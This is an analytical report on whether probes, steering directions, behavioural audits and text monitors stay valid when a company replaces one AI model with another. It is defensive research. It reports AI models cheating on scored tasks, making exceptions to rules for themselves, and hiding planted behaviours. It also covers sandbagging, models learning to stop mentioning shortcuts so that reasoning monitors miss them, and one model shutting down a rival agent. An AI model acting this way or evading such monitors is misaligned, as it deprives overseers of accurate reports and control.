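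Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts to translate probe and steering directions between models. They made 12 comparisons across three models and two concepts. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. The translated steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the new model's own direction. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering direction kept a smaller percentage than the probe.

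The individual cases were less clear. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a tool as shared if it kept at least 80 per cent and as weakly shared if it kept under 50 per cent. By these criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. In one of the other three, the models shared the probe but not the steering direction, and in two they shared both. The cases also overlap, because the same three models appear in all of them.

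Part of the gap comes from the AUROC scale. The translated probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of class separation (d′), though this was still a larger share than steering kept in nine of the 12 cases. The maps were also less accurate on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text, which may have weakened the steering. Probes also carried over better than steering for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question. Translated probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of above-chance performance. On questions the model was unsure about, translated steering produced 30 to 79 per cent of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the model's own direction produced.

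Other studies report much better transfer of steering. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, translated steering directions for 11 concepts between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The translated directions worked about as well as the models' own. For example, Llama2 produced harmful content in 96 per cent of tests when steered with directions from the other two models, the same rate as with its own direction, and in none without steering.

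The main results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. For seven of the concepts, the steering direction is the average difference between the model's states on pairs of these texts. If there are fewer texts than entries in the old model's state, a linear map can usually match them all exactly, and the translated average then equals the new model's own by construction. For some concepts, matching the new model's own direction proves little because even that direction had almost no effect. For example, Llama2's own sycophancy direction raised its sycophancy only from 69.2 to 70.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence by reporting that transfer also succeeded with maps fitted on texts about a different concept, and from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.

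In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction of change in a given layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation from one model's directions to the other's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

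The researchers judged the translated pushes by their side effects on other words. A push towards "dog", for example, should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Across about 2,500 other words, the translated push's effects had a rank correlation with those of the new model's own push of 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late layers. When the map could stretch the space as well as rotate it, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched words, the correlation was zero or below. This is strong evidence that the models respond to such pushes in similar ways, even though they came from different developers.

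But a rank correlation measures the pattern of the changes, not their size, so these figures don't conflict with the loss of strength that Sadeghi and Becker measured. Murphy and Brostow moved directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The effect had the right sign in every pair, but it was only 20 to 23 per cent as strong as with the receiving model's own direction. Their tests used single words, which are much simpler than behaviours such as refusing a request or misleading a user.

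*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) shows that a map between models can preserve the information in an activation state without preserving the state's effect on the model. A small trained network translated whole activation states between three pairs of language models. In 45 to 50 per cent of cases, the translated state was closest to the receiving model's own state for the same question, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated states into the receiving models while they were generating text, and checked whether the output came closest to the original question. It did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none of the 30 trials for either pair that ended in Mistral-7B. The test used only ten questions, and replacing a whole state is a harsher intervention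 than adding a direction.

A probe only has to work on states that B produces by itself. Steering moves B into states it might never otherwise reach, and the result depends on what the later layers do with them. In the example with the annoyed user, the probe for disagreement carries over perfectly, but raising the disagreement activation changes A's answers and not B's.

### When the mechanism matters

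For a monitor that only raises flags, it doesn't matter which circuits B has or whether B uses the property it detects when answering, because the monitor can be tested directly on labelled examples from B. The monitor may fail on later traffic that the examples didn't cover, but it could fail on A for the same reason.

This no longer holds once a safety tool changes the activations. Suppose the company steers A away from harmful answers whenever the probe raises a flag. A good AUROC on B is evidence that the probe works on B, but not that the steering does. The team has to measure on B how much the steering changes the answers and how much it damages ordinary ones.

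Auditors can't ignore circuits if their conclusion depends on the mechanism. Predictions about untested situations depend on it, for example that A will keep its answer when a user is annoyed but doesn't disagree. So do repairs, such as switching off the attention head that the auditors blamed. In B, that head may have a different function, and the prediction may fail even if B gave the same answers as A throughout the audit.

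Auditors can make such conclusions easier to recheck by describing what a component does. "Head 25 in layer 30 suppresses refusal" applies to only one model, but a team can test "Removing a single direction stops the model from refusing" on any model. He and colleagues needed at most 200 requests to certify the second claim on each of five models. The audit report should include the base and donor inputs, the success threshold and the search method, so that the team can look for the mechanism in B and run the same interventions. If the effect is well above the threshold, a few hundred interventions may be enough.

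## What behavioural audits can carry from one model to the next

The auditors' other conclusion, that A drops correct answers when users push back, concerns only A's behaviour. The company can reuse the method by running the same conversations and tools on B, or reuse the conclusion by assuming, without a new test, that B gives way as often as A did. The method carries over if it would find the behaviour in B whenever B has it. The conclusion carries over only if B matches A at the behavioural level, at least in the situations the auditors studied.

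### Testing audit methods on planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a model's faults, so it is hard to tell how many an audit missed. Auditing games get round this by having one team train a model to have a hidden behaviour, which a second team then tries to find without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. In the other, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors.

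AuditBench consists of 56 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. One behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong, is close to the company's problem.

Each behaviour appears in four models, trained in different ways. The researchers taught the behaviour by fine-tuning each model on either transcripts of an assistant showing it or 40,000 invented documents describing the model showing it. The models then often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour. They trained half of the models only to imitate answers that didn't reveal it, and the other half with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also treats confessions as examples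 of what not to write.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a model, used any extra tool it had, and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0 per cent, used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because in two thirds of the runs it never tried the technique.

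The researchers also tested five white-box tools, which read or change activations. Two used steering and one used a sparse autoencoder. Their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

| Behaviour taught with | Concealment taught with | Average effect of white-box tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
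| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the models in the first row, they would have concluded that these tools help auditors. On the models in the last row, nine of the 12 tools, counting all kinds, did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The models in the table share a base model and a set of planted behaviours, so they are more alike than A and B are likely to be. Even so, a method that worked on one group could fail on another.

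This may be partly because the tools best suited the models used to develop them. The researchers refined the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had learned concealment by imitation. A company that refines its audit on A and then runs it on B would be in the same position.

A tool can also make one behaviour easier to identify and another harder. Petri, an automated auditor, holds many test conversations with a model and summarises them. Agents that could read its summaries identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents, because they relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of their own.

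These success rates matter most when an audit of B finds nothing. Averaged across tools, agents found the hidden behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a hidden behaviour. If we ignore false alarms, a clean audit lowers that estimate to about 5 per cent if B is like the easiest models, but only to about 8 per cent if it is like the hardest. The team usually can't tell which group B resembles.

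### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, since narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompt and sampled new answers to see which edits changed them.

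In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

The researchers used these experiments to test white-box tools. A second agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools that describe activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, regardless of which company's model made the predictions. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

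This result shows that a tool's success in an auditing game is weak evidence about its value on B, whose faults will mostly be natural. The tools may still be useful for auditing, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour, and the agents could not use tools that intervene on the model.

The method of editing prompts and counting answers carries over much better. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on five models from three families, and it needs no access to activations. Their explanation of Gemma's mistake doesn't carry over in the same way, because the names may not mislead another model. The company can likewise give B the conversations in which users pushed back against A, with and without the pushback, and count how often B changes a correct answer.

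### How much behaviour changes between versions

The evidence suggests that a habit can change sharply from one version to the next, and an overall score may hide such changes, so the company has reason to run this test on each new version.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios, for instance by exploiting a loophole in a task's scoring. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. An auditor who applied the older model's rate to the newer one would have overestimated its cheating rate nearly eightfold. The change of generation may not explain the whole gap, because Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models, so the two may also differ in size. Even so, the results show that two models from the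 same developer can behave very differently.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the same rate, 4.1 per cent, for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Models with equal rates can still behave differently. Suppose each model attempts 25 scenarios 40 times and cheats in 41 of the 1,000 runs. One model might cheat almost every time in a single scenario and hardly ever elsewhere, while the other cheats once or twice in each. A warning about the scenario where the first model cheats would not help users of the second.

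The rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A finding about A therefore applies to A with a particular test and set of instructions, and the team has to keep both the same when it compares A with B. Similarly, Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

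Similar results on most tests can also hide a change in one behaviour. For example, B might score about the same as A on nearly all of the company's alignment tests, but more often fail to mention that something, such as a missing file, has blocked its work.

The two models' overall patterns are similar enough to treat them as equivalent for many purposes. But if the company's staff relied on A to report missing files, they would trust B too much. The team would find the change only if it reran a test for this specific habit. A finding about a habit that no standard test covers, such as giving way to users on a particular subject, would need its own test.

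Rerunning a test also requires enough conversations. Suppose A gave way in 20 per cent of 500 conversations. The 95 per cent interval is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a result of 22 per cent on B would not show that B is worse. Rare behaviours are harder to rule out. If B never misbehaves in 500 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 of the company's million daily requests.

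Larger samples don't help if B recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. If B recognises the auditors' conversations more often than A did, the two models could get the same score in the audit and still behave differently with real users.

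### Findings that depend on limited capability

An auditor can have two reasons for concluding that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause one, or it may be able to but have no tendency to try. The reason determines which other models the conclusion covers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the first kind of reason when it considered whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and noted that it covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This limit is sensible because if Opus 4.6 can't do something, a weaker model probably can't either, but a stronger one might. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued in that earlier report that its assessment of Claude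 Opus 4 and 4.1 applied to future models within a specified scope.

Anthropic had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" for about six months, but by August 2026 it had raised the rating to "low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia reports. The report with the new rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally. In one experiment, where several agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

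The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Whether such a judgement applies to a more capable successor depends on why the risk is low. If it is low mainly because the current models can't do enough harm, the finding stops applying as capability grows.

The successor could have the same tendencies as the current models and still be more dangerous, because limited ability would no longer prevent the harm. To extend the finding to more capable models, Anthropic would need good evidence about what its models tend to do.

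The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant. More capable models could find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. So a company couldn't carry over its risk estimate to a more capable model, even if the cheating rate stayed the same.

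### Monitors that read only text

A monitor that reads only what a model writes seems to avoid most of the difficulties of moving a probe. The monitor is usually another language model told what to flag. It doesn't need access to activations, so A and B can differ in width, vocabulary and every neuron. The company can connect the monitor to B on the first day and get meaningful scores.

However, the monitor depends on what the model tends to write in its reasoning. The UK institute AISI measured cheating with a monitor that read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flagged any step that broke the rules. This works well on a model that writes down what it is doing. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself. A monitor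 that looks for stated concerns might catch the first pattern and miss the second. If a model wrote nothing about the rules, its actions would be the only evidence.

Training could change how often a model mentions the shortcuts it takes. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. It might take as many as before but leave 40 per cent of them unmentioned, up from 10 per cent.

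A monitor that recognises a shortcut only when the reasoning mentions it could catch at most 90 per cent of shortcuts before this training and at most 60 per cent afterwards. The team would see a third fewer flags and might think the model had improved. When a copied probe stops working, the team can sometimes tell from a shift in its scores on harmless traffic, but here they would see only the drop in flags they were hoping for.

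Such a monitor can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A takes shortcuts in 10 per cent of tasks and mentions 90 per cent of those shortcuts, so the monitor flags 9 per cent of tasks. Model B takes shortcuts in 12 per cent of tasks but mentions only 60 per cent of them, so the monitor flags 7.2 per cent and B looks safer than A.

These numbers are invented, but developers face the problem in practice. Mazeika told IT Brew that reinforcement learning can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors when that is the most efficient way to earn a reward. Mazeika said safety researchers had discussed this for some time, but it was mainly theoretical until recently.

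A team can check for this by finding shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning, for example by giving B tasks with known loopholes and inspecting the results, and then counting how many of those cases the monitor flags. AISI used examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how often its monitor missed it, and still treats its published rates as lower bounds. The examples have to come from B, because a miss rate measured on A's openly described shortcuts is a poor guide to the miss rate for a model that has stopped describing them.

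### The EU rule on similarly safe models

European regulators have had to decide when a developer may rely on the assessment of an earlier model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers four main risks: help with biological, nuclear or similar weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company normally has to fully assess each risk and involve independent evaluators.

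The Code relaxes some of these duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the company developed it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must also meet three conditions, which the company applies to each risk separately.

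| Condition for the new model | Evidence | Level of sameness tested |
|---|---|---|
| The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | Its own analysis of risk scenarios | None directly |
| The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases | Test results | Behavioural |
| The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk | What the company already knows | Mostly behavioural |

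None of the conditions requires matching neurons, features or circuits. The third condition mentions design, but two models with the same design can have very different internals, as did the GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. The conditions don't require equal outputs either. The Code mentions "minor increases in capabilities" when it explains the benchmark condition, so the scores seem to be meant mainly to measure what the model can do. Two models with equal scores on such benchmarks can still differ in how often they mislead users.

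A company that meets the conditions doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations of the model for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

The rule makes most sense for models that a company develops together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can extend the result to Sonnet. This is the same inference from a stronger model to a weaker one as in Anthropic's February report. If Opus can't help a novice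 build a weapon, a second full assessment of a weaker model would probably add little, and the evaluators could spend the time on a more capable model.

The inference is much weaker for risks that depend on a model's tendencies. The Code lists deception and misalignment among the possible sources of loss of control, and a less capable model doesn't necessarily have better tendencies. The third condition covers tendencies, but only known differences in them. If a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, its benchmark scores might not change. A company that didn't look for unmentioned shortcuts would then have no known difference to report, and the exemption would also remove the outside evaluators who might have found one.

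Low benchmark scores can also mislead. Anthropic's risk report warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a model that appears weaker than the reference may not be. The Code partly addresses such problems by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. But it doesn't specify the margin's size, which is hard to calculate for a behaviour that hasn't been tested.

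If the rule lets a model that skipped parts of the assessment serve as the next reference, increases that are negligible at each step could add up over several releases. Comparing every new model with the last one that went through the full assessment would prevent this. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped. The company may release another model in that time, although the Code still requires it to act if it finds that a model's risks are unacceptable.

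The exemption will rarely cover the company's move from A to B. Companies usually replace a model with a more capable one, and B's higher benchmark scores would disqualify it unless the increase were minor and didn't materially raise the risk. If B did qualify, the team would still need to rerun the conversations in which users push back, because a model could meet the benchmark condition and still give in far more often than A.

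## What deployed monitors show about the cost of checking and of not checking

Testing safety tools on every new model takes time and money, but skipping the tests may leave a broken monitor running for months. Google and Anthropic have described probes they built for live products, and their accounts give an idea of how much work this testing takes.

### Google's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, almost all of them single short requests, and tested them on a wider range of inputs. In one test, they placed the attack request before, after or in the middle of very long stretches of code.

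A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 13.7 per cent of the short attacks and 99.1 per cent of the long ones. In a long input, the harmless tokens can far outnumber the harmful ones and so largely determine the average. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 3 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request averages 3 on its own, but with 900,000 tokens of code around it the average is about −0.9996, almost the same as for the code alone.

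The design that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, weighting some tokens more than others. With this design, the hidden request still scores 3. The probe missed only 3.0 per cent of long attacks, although it was trained on short examples. Training another type of probe on long examples cut its miss rate from 87.9 to 1.3 per cent, but made training 22 times as expensive. Using a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. A variant that used the single highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

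No design did best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, 26.3 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42.5 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The training data included only 41 conversations with several turns. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

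The model stayed the same in all these tests. If the company's model B accepts longer inputs than A, a perfectly translated probe could still miss most attacks. The team therefore has to test with the kinds of input B's users will send, which may differ from what A's users sent.

### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange as the model writes. About 5.5 per cent of traffic exceeds the probe's threshold and goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

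The researchers compared this system with three that used only text classifiers. They paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
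|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output (oldest) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The system with the probe needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, but the system also needs only an eighth of the compute of the one with two text classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it needs roughly 1 per cent of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is far below the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its original version in 2025, though slightly above the rates of the two systems that preceded the probe.

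The evidence on jailbreaks is less precise than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak. With only one found, the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all three other systems. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions. But the paid testers also found none for the system with two text classifiers, while experts outside the programme did find one.

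The text classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so a broken probe weakens the whole system. If the probe passes on 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, the system catches 85.5 per cent. If an update to the model then halves the share that the probe passes on, the system catches about 43 per cent, even though the classifier works as well as before. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) warned that attackers could exploit the same weakness by finding prompts that only the less compute-intensive monitor classifies as harmless.

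### Whether developers refit their probes

Neither Google's paper nor Anthropic's explains what happens to the probe when the company replaces the model. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their research and one on Sonnet 4.5 for the live system. They probably trained a new probe for Sonnet 4.5, but they don't say so or report how well the Sonnet 4 probe would have worked on it. That result would have been direct evidence on whether probes carry over between successive commercial models.

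According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company deploys classifiers for chemical and biological misuse with all its recent frontier models. It is unclear from this wording whether Anthropic trains new weights for each model. Anthropic staff and outside testers tested the new cybersecurity safeguards for this release. Anthropic used probes to monitor three categories of cybersecurity use for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of that model's system card.

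Anthropic is more open about thresholds. In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it explained that it blocked a wider margin of borderline requests than for previous models and accepted more false alarms as a result. A missed request can do more harm on a more capable model, so even a probe that carries over perfectly from A to B may need a new threshold.

Refitting a probe doesn't guarantee that it works. Kramár and colleagues also trained their probe designs on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets. Their plain linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81, while earlier researchers had got about 0.95 from a similar probe. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had chosen for larger probes. A team that reuses A's recipe on B could make the same kind of mistake, and would notice only if it tested the new probe.

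### What a check consists of

The different parts of the work vary greatly in cost.

| Work | Reported scale | Reusable on B? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the probe | 100 training runs for each of Google's designs | No, but cheap to repeat |
| Labelled requests | 3,175 examples for Google's probes; about 70,000 synthetic prompts in Anthropic's earlier study | Yes, if B's users send similar requests |
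| Setting and checking the threshold | A month of live traffic for Anthropic's system | No |
| Adversarial testing | 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000 | Partly |
| Training a feature dictionary | 800 million tokens for a Mistral chat model, or 5 million to adapt the base model's dictionary | Sometimes, for a successor |

Fitting a probe takes little compute because the model has already produced the activations. Running one takes even less. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

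Labels can be expensive because they require expertise. Google had cybersecurity experts label its short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them.

A threshold depends on how the company weighs false alarms against missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, instead of ten times, the selected design's false-positive rate on ordinary requests fell from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6 to 16.7 per cent. The new weighting may also have changed which of the 100 training runs they kept.

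Adversarial testing is the hardest part to carry over. The four systems in Anthropic's comparison guarded different models, but Cunningham and colleagues consider at least the first two comparable on the grounds that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This is reasonable for a classifier that reads text, but less so for a probe, because replacing the model changes the probe's input. The team can replay old attacks on B with little effort, but people who attack B will look for new ones.

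Testing the probe alone isn't enough either. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. A filter may also be off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The team can detect both problems by sending known harmful requests through the live service and checking whether it blocks them.

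### How many examples a check needs

Suppose the monitor on B flags all of 300 harmful test requests. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent when m is about 1 per cent, so the team can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of examples gives a good estimate of this upper limit when there are no misses. With 30 examples and no misses, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

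The bound holds only for requests like those in the test. A team that wants the same assurance for short requests, long requests and conversations needs 300 of each. A monitor is also unlikely to catch every attack. Google's selected probe would miss about 26 of 300 short attacks, so in practice the team would compare B's miss rate with A's.

Measuring false alarms takes more examples but less labelling. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-positive rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. A rate of 0.05 per cent would produce an average of one flag in every 2,000 harmless requests, so measuring it well takes hundreds of thousands of requests. Live traffic can supply them, and because nearly all of it is harmless, nobody has to label every request.

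This precision greatly reduces the work of reviewing flags. A 1 per cent rate would bring the company 10,000 flags a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. A 0.05 per cent rate would bring 500 flags, which would take about 17 hours.

### When a check pays for itself

Let C be the cost of a check, p the probability that an update has broken the tool, and L the loss if the company unknowingly uses the broken tool. In the simplest case, checking pays when

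pL > C, or L/C > 1/p

Duan's results show big drops in 43 per cent of combinations after LoRA fine-tuning and 2 per cent after quantization. At those rates, a check is worth its cost if a failure would cost more than about 2.3 times as much as the check after fine-tuning, or about 50 times as much after quantization. For a $20,000 check, those thresholds are about $47,000 and $1 million.

These figures depend on what counts as a broken monitor. A company might tolerate some of Duan's big drops. If only an AUROC below 0.70 counts, the probability that a monitor breaks after fine-tuning is about 14 per cent, and the break-even point rises to about 7. Shire and Kim found badly misplaced thresholds in 11 of 18 cases. If those count, the break-even point falls to 1.6.

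The simple formula also assumes that the check finds every failure, never reports one by mistake, and leads to a free repair. Suppose instead that it finds a share s of failures, wrongly reports a failure in a share f of the cases where the tool works, and triggers a repair costing R each time. Checking then pays when

ps(L − R) > C + (1 − p)fR

The left side is the loss the company avoids minus the cost of necessary repairs. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of unnecessary repairs. If the check finds 80 per cent of failures, gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and a repair costs three times as much as a check, the break-even points rise from 2.3 to 6.2 and from 50 to 75.

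These numbers stay low if the repair is easy. Resetting a threshold takes very little work, and Duan's maps restored the ranking without new labels. But if the repair requires collecting new examples of deception, R could be many times C, and the company might do better to switch the probe off and rely on other safeguards.

### Silent misses and visible false alarms

The loss L depends partly on how long a failure lasts. After the update that halved recall in Shire and Kim's study, the company would miss 37 more of the 100 harmful requests it receives each day. Nothing draws attention to these misses, because the people who sent the requests got what they wanted. If the team finds the problem after 90 days, the monitor will have missed an extra 3,330 harmful requests.

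On the first day, by contrast, the team would notice a jump in false alarms such as the fifteenfold rise that Shire and Kim measured on Mistral-7B. Users notice them too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions set off Fable 5's safeguards. These false alarms do limited harm because the service falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Still, too many can drive users away and make real cases harder to find among the flags.

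The company can detect some failures from unlabelled traffic. If an update lowers all the probe's scores, the share of traffic that the probe passes to the text classifier might fall from 5.5 to 1 per cent, which is easy to see. But if only the scores of harmful requests fall, and 100 requests in a million are harmful, missing all 100 would lower the share only from 5.50 to 5.49 per cent. To detect this failure, the company needs requests it knows are harmful. If it sends a few dozen through the live service every day, it might detect a large fall in recall within days instead of months.

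These tests are useful even when the model hasn't changed. In its 2025 report on its safeguards against dangerous weapons, Anthropic noted that the safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

### A quick screen for altered safety training

A much quicker test detects some failures. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents the Activation-based Model Scanner, which checks whether someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training. The scanner runs the model 96 times and takes 10 to 40 seconds.

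The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device and the other asks how to build a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt. It then measures how far apart the two sets of activations are along that direction, in units of their spread, which is the same kind of class separation as d′. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5 for every concept, and gets the most serious warning if it is below 2 for any concept.

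Messenger tested 14 models and gave each one 20 harmful requests. On the harmful-content prompts, two base models without safety training had separations of 0.5 and 0.7, and two models that developers had fine-tuned not to refuse had separations of about 1.3 to 1.4. The scanner also gave its most serious warning for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that complied with 95 per cent of the harmful requests. But two altered models that complied with nearly every request had separations of 4.5 and 5.4, above the passing mark. Messenger then classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and the result matched the model's label in 10 of 14 cases.

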